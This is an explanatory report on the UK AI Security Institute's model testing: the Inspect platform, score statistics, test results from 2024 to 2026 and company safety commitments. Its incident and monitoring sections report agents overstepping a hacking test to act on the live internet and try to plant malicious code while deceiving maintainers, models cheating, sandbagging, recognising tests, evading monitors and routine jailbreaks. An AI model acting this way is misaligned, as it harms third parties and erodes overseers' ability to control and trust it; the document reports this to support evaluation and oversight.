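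Reputation can work like a fine. A firm will test if customers, staff or investors would otherwise punish it by more than £50m. Anthropic's change of practice so soon after Politico's story is consistent with this, though the company may just have needed the time to arrange access. Later evidence is less encouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that the largest had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. With grades this close, a customer who cares about safety has little reason to switch.

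Government contracts may be worth far more to a company than the £20m of sales in the example. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) describes a major deal that Britain signed with Anthropic in February 2025 to help transform public services. A company that wants more such contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with the state's testers, even if nobody makes access to its models a condition. In her reply to the Lords, Donelan cited £2.5 billion that Microsoft had committed to AI infrastructure in Britain and $1 billion that Google had put into a data centre. A government that wants such investment may also hesitate to name an investor that withholds a model.

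The £40m benefit may also be too low, because a state institute can have knowledge that a company cannot buy. AISI can draw on national security expertise when it judges whether a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a network, and a developer may have no other way to learn that its safeguards miss a method known to the intelligence services. In the example, a benefit above £90m would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did, even without a law. Officials gave a similar explanation in November 2024, when they said companies had come forward because AISI was "world leading", though they had an obvious interest in thinking so. The benefit also depends on how much AISI can share with developers, and it was still working out how to tell them about findings that touched on national security.

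## Inspect, the UK institute's testing platform

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to test models. Anyone can read and run it, though AISI keeps its most sensitive test questions secret. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* explained that the licence lets people copy, change and sell the software. A company that had wondered in February how AISI would test its model could now at least examine the software. AISI develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created it.

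### One test from start to finish

*Inspect*, the AI Security Institute's documentation for the software, describes a test as a "task" with three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of samples. Each sample pairs an input, usually a question or instruction, with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for marking answers. One sample asks how to store passwords securely, and its target is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt".

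The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends each input once and collects the reply. That is enough for a question about passwords, but breaking into a computer takes more than one reply, so to test hacking the tester uses an agent, which puts the model in a loop where it can act and see the results. The documentation gives the example of a capture-the-flag exercise, a common training game in which the player searches a computer for a hidden string of text called the flag. The model receives its instructions and writes a command, such as one to list the files on the machine. Inspect runs the command and returns the output, and the model then writes another command or submits a flag. The loop ends when the model submits the right flag, runs out of attempts or reaches a limit.

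The tester chooses the tools and the limits. In the example, the model can run operating-system commands and Python programs. Inspect also has tools for editing text, searching the web and operating a computer. The model gets three tries at submitting the flag, and the run stops after 30 messages. A tester can also cap the time, the cost or the amount of text the model processes. These settings affect the score. According to its *Blog*, the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the caps on agents' computing changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A model may therefore fail an exercise only because the tester allowed it too little computing.

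The model's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, while the model itself usually stays on its developer's servers. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in each command the model requests, according to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI distinguishes three kinds of isolation: restricting the tools the model has, protecting the machine that hosts the sandbox, and controlling what the sandbox can reach over a network. A sandbox can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another, which became important in July 2026.

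Once the model has finished, the scorer marks its answer. For a flag, the scorer only has to check that the submission contains the right string, which is almost impossible to guess if it is long and random. For multiple-choice questions, the scorer compares the model's letter with the correct one. A program can check other kinds of work, such as by testing whether the model produced a valid file or inspecting the state of the sandbox afterwards.

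Free-form answers are harder to mark because two correct answers may share hardly any words. In mathematics, for example, "2x+3" and "3+2x" are the same answer but different strings. Inspect can use a model to compare such answers with the target, but the model under test marks its own answers unless the tester names another. A tester who compares several companies' models should use the same separate judge for all of them, since otherwise a difference in marking could look like a difference in ability. Separate judges also make mistakes, and in 2025 AISI published a statistical method for measuring their reliability.

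Inspect writes a log for every task it runs. A reviewer can open any sample in the log and read its messages, score and settings. From the messages, the reviewer can find out that a model cheated, or that a capable model failed because a tool was broken. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Agents produce far more text than a person can read closely, so AISI has released two more programs, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help reviewers find the relevant passages.

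### The same test on different models

To run a test on another company's model, the tester changes the model's name in the command that starts the test. The dataset, tools, limits and scorer stay the same. Inspect supports more than 20 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and can also run open-weight models on the tester's own machines. For a closed model, the tester needs an API key, a password that identifies a customer's software to the developer's servers.

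A comparison can be unfair even when every model is tested with identical settings, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, and many developers tune their models to work with their own agent software. Inspect can run some of that software directly, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a tester can give every model the same agent or give each model the one that suits it. Using the same agent makes models easier to compare, but using the best-suited agent is more informative for judging danger, because an attacker would use whatever worked best.

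AISI also maintains Inspect Evals, a shared library of ready-made tests. It opened the library in November 2024 with dozens of tests, and by June 2026 there were more than 200, covering coding, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour and tasks for agents. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on the library's first eight months, concludes that building and maintaining such a library requires specialised infrastructure, statistical rigour and community coordination beyond those of ordinary software development. The library saves testers from rewriting standard tests and lets them check one another's results. But developers can download it too, so a high score on a public test is weaker evidence of skill than the same score on a private one.

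The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* introduces an add-on for hacking tests that reduces the setup for each exercise to two configuration files, one for the exercise and one for the machines it needs. Testers can then produce variants, such as the same network with a different prompt or fewer tools. The add-on also encourages them to verify that each exercise has a solution, since failure at an impossible exercise does not measure a model's ability. The institute has used it for single capture-the-flag exercises and for cyber ranges, which simulate the networks of a company or a power grid.

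In August 2025 AISI added sandboxes of different strengths. The lightest uses containers, which separate programs but share the core of one operating system. High-risk tests can run in virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and are harder to break out of. A third option creates and removes large groups of containers as a test needs them. AISI warned at the time that agents might one day attack Inspect from inside a sandbox, and it has since published a test of whether agents can break out.

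An agent can also learn a lot about who is running it without breaking out of its sandbox. In April 2026 AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Such clues could help a model recognise a test and hold back.

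### How much a score can show

Suppose a tester gives a model 40 hacking exercises, with one run at each, and it solves 14. Its pass rate is 14/40, or 35%. Another 40 exercises of the same kind would probably have produced a somewhat different figure, and the standard error estimates how much such figures typically vary. Inspect's built-in scorers report it next to the score, as the AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* shows. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent exercises, the standard error is

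√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.35 × 0.65/40) ≈ 0.075,

or about 7.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, which here means from about 20% to 50%. The model may be able to solve one such exercise in five or one in two, and the test can't determine which.

More exercises narrow the interval, but slowly. Halving it takes four times as many:

| Exercises | Solved | Standard error | 95% interval |
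|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 7.5 points | 20% to 50% |
| 160 | 56 | 3.8 points | 28% to 42% |
| 640 | 224 | 1.9 points | 31% to 39% |

Good hacking exercises are expensive to build, and a realistic cyber range much more so, which is why small test sets are common.

Suppose a second company's model solves 18 of the 40 exercises, or 45%. The standard error of the ten-point difference is about 11 points, so the interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +31, which is too wide to show that the second model is better. The tester would need roughly 370 exercises for each model to detect a true ten-point gap four times out of five.

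Because both models took the same exercises, the tester can learn more by comparing them one exercise at a time. If, for example, both models solved 12 exercises, only the first solved 2, and only the second solved 6, then only the 8 exercises on which they differ help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those 8 would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split of 6 to 2 or wider, in either direction, would still occur about 29% of the time, so the results fall well short of supporting a headline that ranks the second model above the first.

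A model often solves an exercise on one run and fails it on the next, because its output involves chance. Running each exercise ten times makes the result depend less on luck, but 400 runs of 40 exercises provide less information than single runs of 400 different exercises. If a model always solves the same 14 exercises and never solves the other 26, it succeeds in 140 of the 400 runs, and the formula with *n* = 400 gives a standard error of only 2.4 points. The right figure is still 7.5, because the extra runs add no information about how the model would do on other exercises. Inspect offers a clustered standard error, which allows for this by treating related results, such as repeated runs of one exercise, as a group.

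Repetition also lets a tester check whether a model can *ever* solve an exercise. The usual measure is pass@*k*, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by an AISI team, defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* separate runs. This is often closer to the real danger than the average success rate, because an attacker can usually try again. A model with a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each run has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If the first model has that 5% chance on 10 of the 26 exercises it failed, ten more runs at each should yield about 4 more solutions. That would raise its score from 14 to about 18 out of 40, which the second model scored in a single run. Two pass rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of runs.

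Pass@*k* also has a weakness, because it counts one success in ten attempts the same as ten in ten. The difference may hardly matter for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it matters a great deal if every failure sets off an alarm. Reporting both the average and pass@*k* lets readers consider both kinds of attacker.

A very low score needs the most care, because a developer may use it to argue that release is safe. If a model solves none of the 40 exercises, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. A model able to solve 7% of such exercises would fail all 40 about one time in twenty. A larger set of exercises does not help if they are poor proxies for real attacks.

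### Who uses Inspect and what it leaves undone

Inspect is widely used outside AISI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, has built its testing platform on top of Inspect. AISI helped CAISI adopt the sandboxes, and other governments' testers use them too. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to the code.

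Testing models at scale also requires computers, secure accounts and a way to track what each test costs, none of which comes with Inspect. The Engineering Playbook, which AISI released that month, describes how the institute runs all this, including how it hosts the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. A new institute can copy this setup instead of designing its own.

Shared software makes results easier to reproduce, but it also spreads mistakes. Inspect's developers recently fixed a fault in which blank options in a multiple-choice question could shift the answer letters, which could cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Every organisation that used the affected code would have made the same error, so agreement between their results would not have revealed it. But outsiders can find and report faults in public code, which they can't do with a company's private tests.

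Inspect provides tests but not the models to run them on. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, at the normal price, but testing one before release still requires the developer's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this arrangement "has been under threat".

Still, free software weakens some of the excuses for not testing. A developer can run the public tests itself before AISI tests the model, and can give AISI its logs to check. A small country's institute can test models without spending years building tools. If several institutes use the same format, a company could in principle prepare one set of tests for all of them, which would ease the worry that every government will want its own. But the software does not define what score counts as dangerous.

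### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this in August in its *Incident Report* (2026). The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

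In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

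The agents did not escape from the sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, as a human attacker would have, and the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests were off. Of the protections described in AISI's own sandboxing guidance, those for the host machine held, but the network controls were too loose. Nobody had told the agents not to interfere with systems outside the sandbox. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends.

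The design of the test also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't complete the exercise without going beyond its scope, the sort of error that checks for solvability should catch. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had only general security monitoring, which picked up the traffic afterwards, and did not monitor the agents' actions in real time. Inspect already let testers set rules for approving an agent's commands, so the weakness probably lay more in AISI's setup of the test than in the software.

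The numbers are a poor guide to how often a model would do this elsewhere, and AISI said it could not estimate that likelihood. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but most of its actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. Agents in later runs also found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent and the standard error formula doesn't apply to them. AISI was unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. An agent that thought the whole internet was part of the game would be dangerous for a different reason from one that knowingly deceived a real person, though the harm to that person might be the same.

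Most public information about the incident comes from AISI, which both made the mistakes and investigated them. It published failings that an institution protecting its reputation might have left out, such as not revisiting its decision on internet access as models improved. It also said it planned an independent review by METR, and in October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

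### The rebuilt test environment

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had made three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency. Tests no longer have internet access by default, and testers must justify it and limit what an agent can reach. New monitoring tracks tests as they run and can flag or block actions outside their scope. AISI also now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may overstep its limits, and confines the possible damage in advance. It described these changes as the first phase of the work.

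These changes fit *Securing AI testing environments*, advice that the Australian government published in November. It warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. An instruction to leave outsiders alone would have been worth including in July, but AISI could not have counted on an agent to follow it.

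Tighter limits may make the tests less realistic. Real attackers have the whole internet, including tools and information that a tester may not think to provide, so a model that does poorly in a test might do well when an attacker uses it. AISI can make the tests somewhat more realistic by copying useful material into the closed range, but this takes more work. It has also begun to test for unsanctioned attacks in simulations, where an agent can try to deceive someone without involving a real person.

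The incident adds a risk for developers deciding whether to give AISI a model, one that played little part in the arguments of 2024, when companies spoke of leaks and delay. In July, versions of two companies' models with their filters off targeted strangers while a government body was testing them, although AISI lost no model and no agent attacked its systems. If the malicious code had gone through, its victims might have blamed the developer as well as AISI. The pause was also awkward for companies with launches that summer, because they could not have had AISI's riskiest cyber tests even if they had asked for them.

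Refusing AISI access would not remove the risk. Developers have to run the same sort of test themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own shortly before. A company that tests its models only in-house depends entirely on its own staff to notice when an agent oversteps. Anthropic and OpenAI also learned something from AISI's test about how their models behave under pressure, which is much better to learn before customers have the same capabilities.

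The stronger response is to negotiate the conditions of the test. RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and produced a matrix of the security risks of different kinds of access. A developer could use a similar matrix to decide which version of its model to supply for each test. It could supply the unfiltered version for closed ranges and require live monitoring wherever an agent can reach the internet. It could also agree with AISI in advance on who may stop a run, how quickly the developer hears of a problem and who warns the people affected.

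## What the tests found, from 2024 to 2026

In AISI's first published tests, in 2024, the best models could solve hacking exercises written for schoolchildren. In its latest tests, in December 2026, two models broke into a well-defended simulated company network without help. The companies have since replaced the 2024 models, so the early scores are out of date, but AISI still faces the problems it had in measuring those models.

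### Five unnamed models in 2024

AISI ran its first published tests in April 2024, on five models already in public use. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) calls them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, AISI declined to name the models or their developers.

The hacking test consisted of 83 public capture-the-flag exercises for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 that AISI's experts wrote and kept private. Each model had three tries at each exercise. The best models solved more than half of the high-school exercises but made little progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the private exercises as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised solutions.

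The chemistry and biology results looked more alarming, though the tests measured only knowledge. AISI asked over 600 private questions and compared the models' written answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each. Most of the models did about as well as the experts, but a person who gets a correct answer about a laboratory method may still be unable to carry it out. AISI was already planning tests of longer scientific tasks and running trials that compared people working with and without a model.

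Another model marked these answers. It rarely accepted an answer that human markers had rejected, but it was less reliable on partly correct ones. Its agreement with the human markers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.8 among the human markers.

AISI tested whether models could work alone by giving them software tasks graded by how long a skilled engineer would need. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a person less than an hour. No model completed any of the tasks that would take more than four hours. The models often planned these well, then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes.

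The models' safeguards did worst in the tests. One model answered up to 28% of UK AISI's private harmful questions without any attempt to trick it. When AISI used simple attacks, all four models it reported on answered almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. The attacks did not make the models noticeably less accurate on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably correct too. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

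### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Later that year AISI and its American counterpart tested two named models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released 22 October 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (released 5 December). The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before the launch and published them within a month after it.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the previous Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards, and adds the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison. Both reports give the length of access only as "a limited period".

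| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking exercises | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking exercises | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving an AI model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

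Most of these differences are too small to rank the models. On the American hacking exercises, for example, o1 solved 18 of 40 in at least one of ten runs, and the best comparison models solved 14. It solved every exercise that any other model solved, plus four that each of those models missed. If two equally good models differed on four exercises, one of them would solve all four about one time in eight. The three exercises that only o1 solved all concerned cryptography, where the institutes saw signs of a new ability.

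The British hacking set had 47 exercises, 15 public and 32 private, which experts graded by the skill a person would need. Only 13 of the exercises in the o1 test were at apprentice level, which means one to three years' professional experience, so a single exercise could move the score by almost eight points. In the full report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put the model's apprentice score at 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% in its own test and 46% as a comparison model for o1. Chance, changes to the agent software or a different way of counting could explain a ten-point difference.

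Only the American institute published its biology results. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. In the full report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables. But when testers gave it software for working with biological data, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also improved o1's results. Without them, the testers would have missed much of what either model could do for a biologist or for someone trying to misuse biology.

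Testers at the American institute got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. Testers at the British institute used both public and private methods and found that they could "routinely" do the same.

### Attacks on safeguards in 2025

In 2025 AISI began testing safeguards over months, as the developers changed them. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2025 post about the institute's voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both developers published their own accounts that month, which are more specific about what the companies repaired.

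OpenAI had AISI attack the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It gave AISI less restricted versions of its models and unpublished details of the safeguards. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its filters further. The American institute, by then called CAISI, found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

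Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. The testers found that hidden instructions and disguised requests could get past the filters. They also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. Anthropic reported that it restructured its safeguards in response to the jailbreak, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

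These cases are the best public evidence that government testing has made models safer. The evidence is limited because the companies chose what to disclose and published no figures that would let an outsider compare the safeguards before and after the repairs.

AISI's own figures suggest that safeguards improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user but would hardly deter a determined group, which needs to find only one universal jailbreak and can reuse it until the developer notices.

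In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems. The 40-fold figure therefore measures progress against manual attacks, which may soon be out of date, because the hours an expert would need matter much less to an attacker who can automate the search.

### The Trends Report and the hacking tests of 2026

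The safeguard figures come from the AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarises the report's main finding, that models had improved in every area tested. In some aspects of chemistry and biology, they far surpassed PhD-level experts. Twenty months earlier, most models had only matched such experts, though on a different set of questions.

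During 2026 AISI relied more on cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. Ranges reflect the real threat more closely than separate exercises do, because a model that does well on those may still fail to combine the skills into an attack. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company with weak defences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish one of AISI's multi-step attacks. AISI also found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling time had shortened.

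AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. Defenders can use the gap to estimate roughly how long it will be before anyone can download a model with the abilities AISI finds in a closed model today, and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

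AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted none and followed many of the practices they would recommend to a real company. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to learn whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself.

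Two OpenAI models completed AISI's hardest cyber range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

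A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so the true rate on this range is probably high. It is much harder to know how the models would do on other networks, because every run attacked the same one. Constantin's qualifications to the result also include a misconfiguration. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not reflect public use. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other laboratories' models in future, so Anthropic's latest models are missing from the comparison.

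AISI also tests what models do without being asked. In September, two months after the incident in its own tests, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model that can break into a hardened network and sometimes attacks targets nobody gave it is more worrying than a model that does only one of these things.

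AISI has published less about biology. In October 2026 it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The method worked and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but further training could undo its effect.

### What changed because of outside tests

The repairs of 2025 show that outside findings can lead companies to change their safeguards, but no company is known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of something AISI found.

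The upgraded Sonnet is the clearest example of a model released on schedule even though testers could regularly get past its safeguards. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before the launch. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that the joint test took place. Releasing the model was defensible because it was not much more capable than others already on sale, most of which had the same weakness. The same decision would be much harder to defend for a model that can break into hardened networks.

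The effect of testing is less certain for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it about a week later with its own highest rating for cyber danger, "Critical". AISI said its results supported that rating, but neither organisation has said whether they influenced OpenAI's decision to assign it. The results were still of some use to defenders, because the National Cyber Security Centre used them to urge organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

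Many of the other results are confidential, including AISI's biology findings on Sonnet and o1, so outsiders can't tell whether a company repaired a dangerous fault or ignored it. The published cases probably understate how often testing has led to repairs, since companies and AISI have little reason to describe every small fix. They may also understate how often companies rejected AISI's advice, which neither side has much reason to publicise.

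### Why a test can miss what a model can do

Testers can only report abilities they manage to draw out. The version of o1 that the institutes received often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to help it recover, but warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. They also stopped each run of the American hacking exercises after 100 messages. Most models' scores had levelled off by then, but o1 was still solving more exercises, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

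This problem has grown as models have learned to work for longer. In Zero Energy, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or more, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. The model would have looked far less dangerous, and the score alone would not have shown that the time limit was the reason.

The kind of access matters too. When Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that AISI had apparently received only very shallow access. The critic inferred this from what Anthropic had left unsaid, so it may be wrong. The critic also warned that users, with much more time and better methods, might bring out dangerous abilities that the testers had missed. That general argument is sound, and the institutes made much the same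 point about their own tests that autumn, predicting that users would find more ways to improve the models and get around Sonnet's safeguards.

A short testing window makes these problems worse. AISI wrote that it had too little time with o1 to assess the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Its four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were enough for a dozen successful runs, because testers can run many copies of a model at once. But a run can take two days, so if the model had failed, the testers would have had time for perhaps one revised attempt.

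Some models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual, or fail on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In late 2025 AISI studied whether four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage research on AI safety. It built simulated coding sessions and asked the models to tell them apart from real ones, and they did little better than chance. This result is encouraging for this type of test, but it covers one kind of work and models that are now a year old. AISI could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so it had less evidence about what GPT-5 had noticed. In December 2025 it also published an evaluation of ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

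Cheating distorts results in the other direction, by raising scores. The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the amount of cheating it detected in its cyber tests as a minimum, since its monitor can miss cases. In the most striking case, a faulty set-up had made the exercise impossible. AISI reported that the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The score for that run would not have measured hacking skill, but the attempt showed how the model behaved when it could not succeed honestly.

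Even a thorough test applies only to the version tested. The version of o1 that the two institutes examined lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, and both warned that an updated model might give different results. A released model may have stronger safeguards than the tested version, and it may also be more capable because it handles tools better.

### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

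Testers often rely on a model's written reasoning to notice these problems, and AISI's most recent findings suggest that this evidence is getting weaker.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. A common method is to have a second model read the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and block harmful steps before they take effect. Since May 2026, AISI has tracked the properties that make agents monitorable in its pre-release testing. Taylor and colleagues found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

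AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, describes three changes. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when someone asks them to. When testers told recent models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

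The models in the third result were following instructions, so it shows what they can do but not how often they would try it unprompted. The first result is harder to guard against, because a model that becomes good enough to manage without writing down its reasoning will leave less of it to see, even if the model hides nothing. AISI believes no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

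## How well companies kept their promises, 2024 to early 2026

AISI could test the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-6.2 Astra before launch only because their developers agreed. In 2024 companies promised more cooperation of this kind, first at a summit in Seoul and then in agreements with the American institute. By early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were regularly giving government testers unreleased models. Other companies that had signed the same text in Seoul had done much less.

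### What companies promised in 2024

Britain and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) on 21 May 2024, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the first 16 signatories. Nine were American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu (China).

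The Bletchley testing statement had left open what should happen if a model tested badly. In Seoul each signatory promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't do so. It also promised to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing its models.

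Each company still chose its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. It had to consider the results of outside tests only "as appropriate", and the words "if at all" allowed it to report that it had used no outsiders. No company promised to give AISI a model. Where the text gives governments a role, it mostly means the "home government" of the country where a company has its headquarters, and none of the 16 had its headquarters in Britain. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the magazine asked DSIT whether voluntary promises were enough, given AISI's trouble with access, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

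On 29 August the American institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British partner. This was a much clearer commitment than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts, and both companies acted on it within four months, in the joint tests of Sonnet and o1. But the memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

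### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind was the first company to let AISI test a model before release, but a year later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it its most capable, and opened it to all free users within days. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a report when the model launched fully.

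When reporters asked Google about the missing safety report, the company described only internal tests. It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

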